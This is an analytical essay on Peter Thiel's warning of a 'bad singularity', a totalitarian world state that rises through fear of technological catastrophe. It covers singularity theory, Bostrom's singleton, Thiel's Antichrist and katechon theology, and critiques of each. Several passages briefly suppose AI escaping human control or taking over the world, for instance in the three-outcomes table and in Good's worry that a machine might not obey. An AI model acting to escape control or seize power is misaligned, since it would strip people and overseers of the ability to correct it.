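# The "bad singularity" and the fear that centralised control will capture technological acceleration

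## What "bad singularity" means and how it differs from the hoped-for singularity

In futurist writing, a singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Machine intelligence usually drives it. A "bad singularity" is, loosely, any disastrous outcome of that change. The phrase took on a political meaning on 26 June 2025, when the New York Times published columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Thiel argued that people who talk about existential risks should also talk about "another type of a bad singularity", which he identified as "the one-world totalitarian state".

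The remark was a small part of a conversation mostly about Thiel's belief that Western civilisation entered a long stagnation in the 1970s, which The Nation (2025) summarised that week. Within days, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2025) wrote an essay about the remark. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* agrees with Thiel about centralised power but disagrees with him about stagnation. Thiel has since expanded the idea into a theory of the Antichrist, through lectures in San Francisco and Rome and two co-authored essays in the religious journal First Things (Fortune, 2026).

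The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent dictatorship could meet the second part of this definition even if everyone survived, and Bostrom's lists of existential risks include one. Bostrom would therefore count the world state as an existential risk, whereas Thiel treats it as a separate danger.

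A world state is a single government with effective authority over the whole planet and no independent rival. It need not be totalitarian. The political scientist Juan Linz, who studied Franco's Spain in the 1960s, distinguished authoritarian regimes from totalitarian ones. Authoritarian regimes monopolise political office but tolerate some independent churches, businesses and associations, while totalitarian regimes try to control all of social life and allow no organised opposition. Thiel's phrase combines the claim that one government will rule the planet with the claim that it will want to run everything, and an argument for the first does not establish the second.

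### The singularity of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered this field through the mathematician John von Neumann. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he told his friend Stanislaw Ulam in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before, but he did not explain how this would happen.

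I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He hoped it would do the rest of humanity's inventing, but worried that it might not obey.

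Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its name. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes his January 1983 column in Omni magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that column he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. At a NASA-sponsored symposium a decade later, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways to create such intelligence: more powerful single computers, networks that become intelligent as a whole, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

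In the same essay, Vinge said he thought nobody could prevent the singularity. He argued that even if every government understood and feared the threat, each advance in automation brings such a military and economic advantage that a country which forbids it ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument makes a world state of the kind Thiel fears unlikely, unless the state forms first and removes the competitors.

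Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, was by far the most hopeful of the three. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* describes a future period in which technology changes so rapidly that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", mostly for the better, as people merge with their machines and overcome disease and even death. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, he expects an AI that can do whatever any human can do by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045. Kurzweil bases his forecast on a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technology that he believes makes the singularity inevitable.

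Kurzweil did see dangers, and one passage of his 2005 book closely anticipates Thiel, twenty years before the Times interview. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up research into the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil accepted narrow bans but replied that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on every front. He was arguing against attempting a general halt, whereas Thiel warns that somebody may succeed in one.

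All three writers borrow some authority from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, typically because its value goes to infinity. An exponential trend has no such point. If capability x grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = kx, the solution is x = x₀e^(kt), which is finite at every date. Reaching infinity in finite time requires stronger feedback, such as dx/dt = kx², where each gain in capability speeds up the next more than proportionally. The solution is then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(kx₀). Good's argument requires something like the second equation if "explosion" is to mean more than fast growth, and he gave no evidence for either. Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction, and he did not claim that anything would become infinite.

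The phrase "bad singularity" is unlikely to be precise, because "singularity" itself has many meanings. *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* is a published debate between George Dvorsky, a futurist, and Ramez Naam, a novelist. They agreed that the word had gathered too many meanings, and Dvorsky proposed retiring it. Singularity University, which teaches courses on technology, has used it to mean little more than the disruption of an industry, as when digital photography displaced film. Dvorsky and Naam also debated how far machines could improve themselves. Naam believes that smarter-than-human machines are possible, but he objected that being twice as smart as a person does not enable a machine to make itself infinitely smart. He pointed out that many interesting computing problems return something like linear progress for exponentially more processing power. Dvorsky replied that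 nobody expects infinite intelligence, only a climb to a very high level in a short time.

### Three outcomes

The disagreements in this field are easier to follow if we distinguish three possible outcomes. In the first, rapid progress leaves people free and better off. In the second, the technology escapes control and destroys humanity or leaves it with no say over its future. Turing expected something like this as early as 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In the third, a single regime rules everywhere, leaving no foreign country to flee to, no rival to expose its failures and no outside army that might defeat it.

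| | Free and rapid progress | Runaway technology | A regime with no outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds power** | Many people and institutions, able to check one another | Machines, or nobody | One government, company or group |
| **Whether growth continues** | Yes, and its benefits spread | Perhaps, but without regard to people | The rulers decide: they may forbid it or keep it for themselves |
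| **Whether anyone can reverse it** | People can still correct mistakes, though they cannot uninvent the technology | Not after extinction, and probably not after displacement | Only from within, since no outside power remains |

The third outcome may hardly be a singularity by Kurzweil's definition, because a state that forbids research ends the acceleration that gives the word its meaning. But like the other two outcomes, it may be impossible to reverse. The most sensible reading of Thiel's "another type" seems to be that he is extending the metaphor to cover irreversible change without acceleration.

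The categories can also overlap. A machine that took over the world would be a ruler without rivals, and a dictator who relied on machines to govern might lose control of them.

### Earlier uses

Thiel did not coin the phrase "bad singularity", and it has never been a settled technical term. In online arguments about the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI, commenters wondered why Kurzweil did not worry more about a "bad Singularity". They feared a machine indifferent or hostile to human beings.

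Other writers used similar terms. In a 2004 essay, the novelist David Brin distinguished a "positive singularity", in which ordinary people share in spectacular advances without compulsion, from a "negative singularity", in which technology advances rapidly but in ways that people alive today would find "loathsome" (as quoted by Transpolitica). The negative singularity would include a high-technology tyranny but not one that suppressed technology. Brin used a separate category, "retreat", for societies that turn their backs on progress.

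In the other early examples, the threat comes mostly from machines. James Hughes, a bioethicist, opened a 2007 talk published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, with a picture of the cartoon robot Bender bidding farewell to the "meatbags", and called this a dystopian version of the singularity. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes Michael Vassar, who offered a choice between death at the hands of robots and eternal life at that year's summit, an annual conference on the singularity. Goertzel's (2004) *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, an essay on the ethics of creating superhuman minds, does refer to politics in its subtitle, "AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother", but its Big Brother is an AI.

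Thiel was part of these circles for years and was thinking about the totalitarian state long before 2025. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview recorded at one of the summits, he called himself a staunch libertarian and traced his politics partly to the totalitarian disasters of the twentieth century. A news report on another summit, reposted by Chess Daily News, quotes him conceding that "an Orwellian state could use this technology", though he thought it might equally bring more accountability.

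At the 2009 summit, Thiel listed common fears and asked a friendly audience to raise their hands for the one that worried them most. A blogger for The New Atlantis estimated that about 15 per cent chose a totalitarian state that used technology to oppress people, perhaps 10 per cent chose robots that kill humans, and 30 per cent chose runaway biotechnology. Another 30 per cent, amid laughter and applause, chose the singularity taking too long to arrive. Thiel said this last danger might be the worst, because a society that has borrowed against future growth needs that growth to happen. He said global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

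In those years, Thiel described a tyranny that used advanced technology. In the 2025 interview, he describes one that comes to power because people are afraid of the technology. He still feared totalitarianism, but his account of how it would arise had changed, and the two accounts have quite different implications for deciding whether to regulate AI.

### The singleton

Bostrom gave futurists a more precise term for concentrated global power. His 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?* defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

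Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves open what kind of agency a singleton is. It could be a democratic world republic, a global dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that had overcome all opposition. Bostrom even allows for a shared moral code, if it includes effective means of enforcement. The United Nations does not qualify, because it cannot compel its strongest members.

Bostrom treats the concept of a singleton as neutral, since the same ability produces both its benefits and its dangers. Independent powers can fall into contests that none of them wants, such as arms races, because each fears what the others will do if it holds back. An agency above them all could end these contests. But if that agency chose badly or served only itself, nobody could overrule it, and its subjects would have no better-governed neighbour to compare it with. Whether a singleton is good depends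 on its aims and on how it treats the people under it, and the definition specifies neither. Thiel's world state is a singleton with bad aims, and much of his argument's force comes from the suspicion that any singleton would acquire such aims.

### Four futures in "Zero to One"

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts long-run scenarios into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Posthumanity means a future in which technology takes people far beyond their present capacities. In the closing chapter of *Zero to One* (2014), his book on start-ups written with Blake Masters, Thiel had already used this scheme to argue for innovation.

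Thiel thought recurrent collapse, the cycle of prosperity and ruin that ancient writers expected, was unlikely. The knowledge on which civilisation depends is now so widespread that he considered total destruction more probable than a long dark age followed by recovery. He took the conventional expectation to be a plateau, in which poor countries catch up with rich ones and then everyone stays roughly where the rich are now. He thought this unstable because, without new technology, competition for scarce resources would lead to conflict, and a global conflict with modern weapons could mean extinction. The fourth future was a take-off towards something much better, of which the singularity is the most dramatic version. The chapter's title, "Stagnation or Singularity?", refers to this choice.

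A permanent world dictatorship is not one of the four scenarios. It would have to count as a plateau, but the chapter's argument against lasting plateaus overlooks it. Thiel ruled out lasting stagnation because rival powers would fight over a fixed stock of wealth. A government with no rivals could suppress the fighting and keep the stagnation. The totalitarian state in the 2025 interview therefore fills a gap in the earlier book. It also makes his old choice harder to state, since stagnation might now last indefinitely instead of ending in war.

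### Two routes to a world state

Novelists had already imagined regimes that hold technology back. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions the galactic society of Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), which has banned AI after a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. The closest forerunner of Thiel's idea comes from Vinge himself. In his novel *The Peace War* (1984), the administrators of an American weapons laboratory gain control of a device that can enclose any target in an impenetrable sphere. They use it to seal away armies, weapons and governments, announce that war is over, and rule what remains as the Peace Authority. They then suppress every technology that might threaten their position. But an underground of tinkerers keeps improving small electronic devices where the Authority cannot easily see them, and about fifty years later it overthrows the Authority.

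The Peace Authority reaches its position in two steps that could in principle occur separately. The first is an example of the *seizure route*, in which a government, company or small group uses advanced technology to take and keep power. The second resembles the *restriction route*, in which central control arises to stop or limit dangerous technology.

On the restriction route, people fear the technology. They or their governments give authority to a central body for protection, so the regime may begin with widespread consent and sincere motives. Thiel described this route in the Times interview, where he called one-world governance "the default political solution people have for all these existential risks" (quoted in Deseret News, 2025) and gave the example of a United Nations "with real teeth" to control nuclear weapons. Growth slows or stops on this route because the central body exists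 to slow it.

On the seizure route, someone uses the technology itself to take control. Whoever holds it needs nobody's consent and has every reason to keep developing it, at least in private. Thiel described this route too, in a talk on how to invest in a singularity that he gave months before the financial crash of 2008. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) reports that he assumed "one entity or one company or one team" would take over the whole world and be worth more than everything else put together. He concluded that investors could profit only by owning a share of that entity or some proxy for it. He did not address the political conclusion, that everyone else would live at its mercy.

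The labels describe how power becomes centralised, and one regime can centralise it in both ways, as Vinge's does. A body set up to limit AI could use the AI it confiscates to entrench itself, and a company that had seized power could forbid everyone else's research in the name of safety. The distinction still matters because precautions against one route can make the other easier. Confining the most powerful AI to a few licensed laboratories reduces the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, and so reduces the fear that the restriction route depends on. But it also leaves those laboratories, and the officials who license them, with the means to seize power.

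## Thiel's case that fear of catastrophe could bring a totalitarian world state

Thiel's argument concerns the restriction route. He claims that if a totalitarian government ever rules the whole planet, it will probably get there by promising to save people from something worse. He does not claim that the world's governments are about to merge, and he gives no probability that they will. He made the argument most fully in two interviews with Peter Robinson, a former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan, recorded in October 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

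### The steps of the argument

Thiel's argument starts in 1945. Earlier generations could read biblical prophecies about the end of the world without much alarm, he says, because the world seemed too big for anyone to destroy. The Napoleonic wars were very violent and the First World War was worse, but neither threatened the whole planet. Nuclear weapons did, and newer dangers include engineered viruses, environmental damage and autonomous weapons guided by AI. Thiel takes these dangers seriously and told Robinson that there was some truth in all of them. He also thought that the effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI, were winning Silicon Valley's debate about the technology.

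The second step in Thiel's argument is that people who fear a danger that could start anywhere and kill everyone will naturally look for an authority that reaches everywhere. *Voyages to the End of the World*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, traces this reaction back to the 1940s. Wendell Willkie, a defeated Republican presidential candidate, argued for world government in *One World* (1943), an enormous bestseller. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without it. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy spoke of an international system that could settle disputes and allow countries to disarm. Thiel's main present-day example is Bostrom, who has considered global governance and intensive policing as protection against technologies that could destroy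 civilisation.

In the second Hoover Institution interview, Thiel concluded that a body set up to stop dangerous AI would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", since stopping nine dangerous laboratories out of ten achieves little if the tenth can end the world. Robinson mentioned the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who favours very large government as long as it leaves each problem to the smallest unit that can solve it, a principle that Catholics call subsidiarity. Thiel replied that the principle fails for exactly these problems, because once people regard climate change or nuclear weapons as an absolute danger, nobody will leave the decision to a city such as Palo Alto.

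Thiel cites Lord Acton's maxim that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and he also uses taxes to show the danger of a world state. Californians who dislike their tax rates can move to Texas, which limits how much California can tax them. Nobody could move out of a world state, so Thiel expects its taxes would be very high. He compares such a state to "East Germany with no escape" and thinks nobody could reverse it.

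The last step in Thiel's argument is that people might agree to a surveillance state if they were frightened enough. He quotes a verse from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians in which people say "peace and safety" just before disaster strikes. He reads the phrase as the slogan of the Antichrist, the false saviour and world tyrant of Christian prophecy. He says a promise of peace and safety would have gained a ruler little in 1750, but would gain one far more when the alternative is the destruction of everything.

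The third step is the weakest. How closely a world authority must watch people depends on how hard the dangerous technology is to make. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes large industrial plants, so inspectors can look for the plants and leave private life mostly alone. Monitoring every keystroke would be necessary only if somebody could build a catastrophic AI on an ordinary computer. That may become possible, but Thiel applies a claim about one technology to catastrophe in general.

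There is also a gap between Thiel's conditional claim and the warning he draws from it. Suppose he is right that any future world dictator would talk constantly about catastrophe. It does not follow that people who talk constantly about catastrophe are likely to bring about a world dictatorship. Bayes' theorem gives the relation:

P(regime | talk) = P(regime) × P(talk | regime) / P(talk)

Even if talk of catastrophe would almost certainly precede a world dictatorship, it is almost no evidence that one is coming, because scientists, campaigners and newspapers have talked this way since 1945 without a dictatorship following. Thiel would need to identify a narrower sign that is common before tyranny and rare otherwise, perhaps a demand for worldwide enforcement with no right of appeal.

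### The plot hole in two novels about the Antichrist

Thiel came to the last step partly through fiction. He admires two books that imagine the Antichrist as a modern politician. In a 1900 tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, a brilliant humanitarian takes power over a united Europe after writing a bestseller that seems to reconcile every opinion. In *Lord of the World* (1907), by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, a charismatic stranger becomes President of Europe and then of the world.

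Neither author explains very well why everyone submits to the Antichrist. In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, a February 2024 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Thiel called the takeover a "daemonium ex machina", a demonic version of the god who appears suddenly to rescue a weak plot. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches, nobody can remember a word of them, and people sell their souls for no apparent reason. Thiel thinks a novelist writing after 1945 could easily supply the missing explanation, because the Antichrist could take over by telling people frightening stories about Armageddon, the final catastrophe in the Book of Revelation.

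Thiel and Wolfe later added three works to this history. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a hidden island has a scientific college that builds submarines and flying machines. Thiel and Wolfe read Joabin, one of the islanders, as a secret Antichrist who will use these inventions to conquer the world, which would be the seizure route. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, and the Americans and Soviets form a world government to protect the planet. Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece* is set eight centuries into the rule of a World Government that suppresses old technology and orders the execution of a scientist who reveals it. Bacon's ruler wins by offering people the benefits of science, while Moore's wins by offering to protect them. Thiel and Wolfe date this change to Los Alamos, where science produced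 the means to end the world.

The identification of Joabin rests on hints such as his name and ancestry, and readers of Bacon need not accept it. The novels can only show that fear makes a plausible plot. Moore's villain is easy to condemn because he has to invent his threat, but the threats in Thiel's own account are partly real. People who ask for protection from them may therefore have good reasons, and Thiel cannot refute those people by exposing a villain.

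### "One world or none" and "Antichrist or Armageddon"

The narrator of *One World or None*, a 1946 short film about the atomic bomb, told viewers that the United Nations must control atomic energy everywhere and that the choice was between life and death. Thiel believes that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is the same question as "One world or none?" in religious language. Armageddon stands for the destruction of the world and the Antichrist for the ruler who unites it.

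The two versions push people towards different answers. "One world or none" presents its options as the only ones, and because nobody wants no world, everyone must choose one world. "Antichrist or Armageddon" offers two evils, so people look for a way to avoid both. For Thiel and Wolfe, the Christian's answer is "Neither". This is why Thiel told Robinson that the biblical language sounds crazier but is more hopeful.

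Renaming the options can stop people from accepting a false choice too quickly, but it cannot show that the choice is false. If small groups could easily make a weapon that would destroy civilisation, and only worldwide policing could stop them, there would be only two options, whatever anyone called them. Thiel's argument therefore depends on what his third way consists of, and he is vague about that. He wants countries to keep trading, but to send negotiators who do not believe in free trade and will hold out for good terms. He told Cowen's audience that he would like a world of many nations that people can move between, with some international layer too weak to control the nations, and admitted that this contained paradoxes. He also wants economic growth, because he expects politics to become nastier and more autocratic without it.

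Thiel's case leaves open what a government should do about an engineered virus. He also makes a concession that brings him closer to his opponents than his language suggests. He has come to believe that technology slowed down after the 1960s largely because it had become frightening, and he wonders whether the slowdown saved us. He told Robinson that the world might already have destroyed itself if progress had been as fast as in the cartoons of his childhood. He noted that Kennedy's confrontation with Khrushchev worked out in 1962 and asked whether it would have worked out every time.

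### From "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" to the lectures in Rome

Thiel wrote about a narrow path between two disasters before he began talking publicly about the Antichrist, in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", published in the Hoover Institution's journal Policy Review in early 2008. Its subtitle, according to Casnocha (2008) in *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment*, claims that in the long run there are "No Good Bets Against Globalization". Thiel reasons that an investor who bets on the collapse of civilisation cannot collect the winnings, and so may as well assume that it survives and ask what would have to be true for that to happen. According to Theopolis Institute's *Global Boom and Bust* (2018), Thiel thought that investors and politicians were dangerously ignoring the possibility of a secular apocalypse.

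In a 2008 passage that the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, reproduced at the time, Thiel described three possible ends to globalisation: a capitalist paradise, worldwide anarchy or worldwide tyranny. He thought the best future followed the "straight and narrow path" between anarchy and tyranny, which was narrow because destructive technology was spreading and human nature was hard to improve. He described anarchy and tyranny then as separate ways for globalisation to fail, but by 2024 he was arguing that fear of anarchy could lead to tyranny.

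Thiel gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September 2025. The organisers banned phones, but somebody leaked recordings, and the Washington Post made them national news in October. Fortune describes how Thiel then escalated the theory in the first essay with Wolfe, a repeat of the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and a second, more pointed essay that summer. Over these two years he hardly changed the central mechanism and mostly added suspects, first in finance and government and then in the history of the Catholic Church.

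### The katechon

If fear has pushed people towards a world state since 1945, Thiel needs to explain why they still do not have one. He borrows an answer from St Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, which mentions a *katechon* (Greek for "that which restrains") that holds back the lawless one until the proper time. The Church has never settled what Paul meant. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian, identified the *katechon* with the existing framework of society and government.

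The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, brought the word into modern political theory. He thought some power had played this part in every age, as the medieval Christian emperors did. He also argued that politics depends on dividing friends from enemies. A government of all humanity would have no enemy, and Schmitt distrusted anyone who claimed to speak for humanity.

Thiel applies the idea mainly to the Cold War. He identifies communism as the ideology of the Antichrist in the twentieth century and anti-communism as the katechon from 1949 to 1989. He told Cowen that anti-communism was violent, hard to justify morally and not really Christian, but that it united people who otherwise had little in common. He thinks the restrainer tends to turn into what it restrains. After 1989 the anti-communist alliance could have disbanded, but President George H. W. Bush proclaimed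 a "new world order", and the alliance began to build a world system of its own. Thiel considers the United States a natural candidate for both Antichrist and katechon, since it is the centre of globalisation and also of resistance to the bad kind.

The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver draws a different conclusion from this material. In a WIRED article that Reader Supported News reposted as *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, the journalist Laura Bullard traces Thiel's interest in Schmitt to conversations with Palaver. Thiel and Palaver both follow René Girard, Thiel's teacher at Stanford, who argued that societies restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat and that the Gospels expose this as murder. Palaver has used Girard's ideas to criticise Schmitt since the 1990s. He argues that a katechon holds violence back by using violence, so a Christian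 who relies on one has returned to the politics of the scapegoat.

Thiel accepts much of this. He told Cowen that he "wouldn't put too much weight on it" and that nobody should identify the katechon with a particular institution. His best reply to Palaver is that politics still needs somebody to do unsaintly work. He told Robinson that Mother Teresa was a greater saint than Constantine, the first Christian emperor, but that he preferred Constantine's kind of Christianity. That position is defensible, but it leaves the concept with little practical use, because if every restrainer is temporary and may become the danger, the theory gives no way to tell which powers people should strengthen now.

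### Why Thiel ranks the regime first

Thiel told Robinson that people should worry about both dangers, but should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". Newspapers discuss nuclear war and runaway AI every day, while anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds outlandish. He suspects that people overlook the danger of a world state because they see it as the solution to all the other dangers. *A remarkable word of warning*, a column in the Christian magazine *WORLD*, summarises his advice as fearing the Antichrist more and apocalypse less.

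A neglected danger can deserve more attention, because the first few people to study a problem may find things that the thousandth would not, but neglect does not make the danger larger. Thiel also exaggerates how neglected the danger of totalitarianism is. Few people discuss the Antichrist, but many have read *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Bostrom lists permanent tyranny among the existential risks, and some of Thiel's audience in 2009 chose a totalitarian state as their greatest fear.

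Thiel's second reason is biblical. In the prophecies the Antichrist comes before Armageddon, and Thiel suggests this may be because people fear Armageddon more. He says he does not know how literally to take this order, and it gives readers who do not accept the prophecies no reason to agree. But he also makes a secular argument that people could give up their freedom to a world government that promised to control AI, and "somehow the AI still goes mad", so that they suffer both disasters. This is a serious objection to any plan that assumes a global authority would be competent, though it applies equally to Thiel's hope that new technology will rescue us.

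The ranking does not depend on AI becoming superintelligent. In October 2024 Thiel rated AI as about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, and he gave Douthat much the same estimate in 2025. He dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence as transhumanist nonsense. His argument only requires that AI frighten people. Drones that select their own targets might do that, and armies have a reason to want them, because they can keep working when an enemy jams the link to the human operator. Even if Good's intelligence explosion is impossible, fear of AI could still lead to a totalitarian state through restrictions.

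### Whether lasting control would need new technology

In the Times interview, Douthat objected that a stagnant world could not produce Thiel's regime, and that permanent stagnation would first require a burst of progress. He gave two reasons. First, most people do not currently fear AI or climate change enough to hand over power, so some frightening new advance would have to make the danger concrete. Second, the totalitarian states of the twentieth century failed partly because their rulers could not know what was going on everywhere, and a lasting world regime would need AI or something like it to solve this problem.

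Thiel first answered that environmentalism was already very powerful, although he did not know whether it was powerful enough to create a totalitarian world state. He said Europeans had only three pictures of a different future to choose from, which were a green one, Islamic law and Chinese-style communism, and that the green one was by far the strongest. Douthat replied that Europe was declining and did not dominate the world. Thiel then admitted that nuclear weapons had not produced a world state, but said they had made science frightening, and that by the 1970s the hippies had won and progress had stopped.

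Douthat objected again that we are merely stagnant and do not live under the Antichrist. Thiel asked whether it was so preposterous to think the world had submitted to "peace and safetyism" for fifty years. His evidence was that foreign governments defer to American regulators on drugs and nuclear power. He said nobody can simply design a small reactor and build it in Argentina, because people would not trust the Argentine regulator. He allowed that ideas might have run out, but he thought a change in culture or in the machinery of government explained the stagnation at least as well.

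These replies partly answer the objection by suggesting that fear can slow technology across borders without a new invention or a world government. They do not show how deference to a regulator becomes control of everybody, or address Douthat's point about knowledge. Thiel could have accepted that point and kept his main claim, because a regime that bans dangerous technology for everyone else can still use it, as Vinge's Peace Authority does. The burst of progress would then come first, frighten people into accepting the regime and supply the tools that keep it in power. But this version requires an AI that can watch the whole world, which is much more than the internet of the 1990s could do.

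Cowen had raised a similar doubt a year earlier. He thought disorder was much likelier than world control, because he could not imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling much of the Middle East. Thiel replied that he would have agreed just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when everyone expected chaotic terrorism all over the world. He said there was less terrorism than expected, and the attacks led instead to the Patriot Act, the 2001 American law that widened government surveillance, and to close tracking of money and people. This is Thiel's best example of the mechanism, because a real attack frightened voters and their representatives gave the state powers that it kept for years. But it shows one national government growing stronger, and does not answer Cowen's question of how anyone would bring rival governments under a single rule.

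### The meaning of "totalitarian"

Thiel returned to the money-tracking example in the San Francisco lectures. According to Reason (2025), he named "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an "Antichrist-like system" of international governance. He complained that hiding one's money had become difficult and that American citizens could no longer escape global taxation. He had told Cowen that leaving the United States was much harder than twenty or thirty years earlier.

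Critics object that this stretches "totalitarian" to cover ordinary regulation, and Linz's distinction supports them. A drug regulator works under a law that elected politicians can amend, and it does not try to run all of social life or forbid opposition. A treaty that lets two countries exchange tax records does not do these things either. Sanctions fit Thiel's category especially badly, because governments impose them on rival states and a world state would have no rivals.

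The best defence of Thiel is that he is describing tools that somebody could use to build a totalitarian state. He told Douthat that there were gradations. The freedom to leave is a matter of degree, and a person who waits until the last border has closed has waited too long. A government that inherited a complete record of everybody's payments could suppress dissent far more easily than one that had to start from nothing. This is reasonable, and it is a good argument for limits on financial surveillance. But it makes "totalitarian" a description of how a later government might use the system, and Thiel still needs to explain how a tax treaty would lead to such a government. Without that explanation, he is frightening people about regulation in much the same way that he accuses others of frightening people about technology.

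### The quarrel with Rome and Pope Leo XIV

Thiel, a Protestant, took the lectures to Rome and expected the Church to ignore them. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, his second essay with Wolfe, published in First Things, describes photographers waiting outside the supposedly secret venue when he arrived. A priest who had not attended asked publicly whether the Church should burn Thiel for heresy, by which the priest meant political heresy against the liberal consensus.

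Thiel and Wolfe respond by claiming Pope Benedict XVI as an ally. They argue that Benedict believed he was living in the end times and mostly kept it to himself. They have good evidence that he took the Antichrist seriously. In 2015, after his resignation, he wrote to a Slovak politician that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". They also argue that he suspected his former colleague Hans Küng, a liberal theologian at the University of Tübingen. Küng promoted a "World Ethos" that would bring peace among nations through peace among religions, and Thiel and Wolfe hear an echo of "peace and safety" in it. Their evidence that Benedict suspected Küng is much weaker. It consists largely of Benedict's amusement that Solovyov's Antichrist has an honorary degree from Tübingen, and an attack on Küng by a philosopher whom Benedict admired.

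More importantly, Benedict does not support the political half of Thiel's theory. In the 2018 remarks that the essay quotes, he feared an anti-Christian creed that society enforces by shunning its opponents, not a government that comes to power by controlling technology. In his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), which the essay leaves out, he called for a "true world political authority", limited by law and subsidiarity, to work for goals including disarmament, food security and environmental protection. Benedict evidently thought that Christians could fear the Antichrist and still want more global governance.

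Some Christians will also object that Thiel makes peace suspicious. He replies that nothing is wrong with peace and safety, and that the trouble begins when a state imposes a Christian ideal by force. He gave Robinson the example of the Good Samaritan, who helps a stranger from another people. Thiel thinks it is good to act as the Samaritan did, but that a government that forced everyone to do so in a world without borders would in some ways be doing the opposite, even though it would seem to be taking the parable further.

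Thiel's disagreement with Pope Leo XIV follows from this argument. Soon after his election in May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with teaching on workers and their dignity, and the new pope thought AI called for a similar response. Leo therefore sees moral and legal limits on AI as part of his job, while Thiel suspects that demands for such limits will bring the tyrant to power. In the leaked San Francisco recordings, Thiel worried that Vice-President JD Vance, a Catholic whose career he helped to launch, was too close to the pope. The second essay, written in the second year of Leo's reign, urges the Church to talk about the end of the world but does not mention Leo.

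Robinson noted that both Benedict and Pope Francis had recommended Benson's novel, so recent popes have shared Thiel's worry about a false saviour who unites the world. They differ from Thiel on whether an international authority can stay within its limits. Thiel argues, as he did about Vermeule, that subsidiarity will not survive a danger that people regard as absolute. To rebut this, the popes' defenders would need examples of international bodies that gained real powers in an emergency and then stayed within them.

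### Palantir and the charge of self-interest

Douthat's other objection concerned Thiel's own investments, which include AI and military and surveillance technology. Palantir sells software that helps armies, police forces and intelligence agencies combine and search their data. Douthat suggested that a ruler who wanted to stop technological progress might make an exception for what Palantir had already built, in which case Thiel would have hastened the arrival of the tyrant he was warning against. Thiel replied that there were many scenarios and that he obviously did not think that was what he was doing. Douthat said he did not think so either, and Thiel went back to discussing the fifty years of stagnation.

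Thiel's reply is about his own intentions, but Douthat had asked what other people might do with the tools. A better answer would have been that free countries have to defend themselves, and that a government that can find terrorists with good software may avoid an attack that would frighten the public into accepting something much worse. On this view, Palantir helps the katechon. But Thiel told Cowen that the surveillance that followed September 2001 was evidence of a drift towards "peace and safety", and Palantir, founded in 2003, grew by selling software to the agencies that carried out that surveillance.

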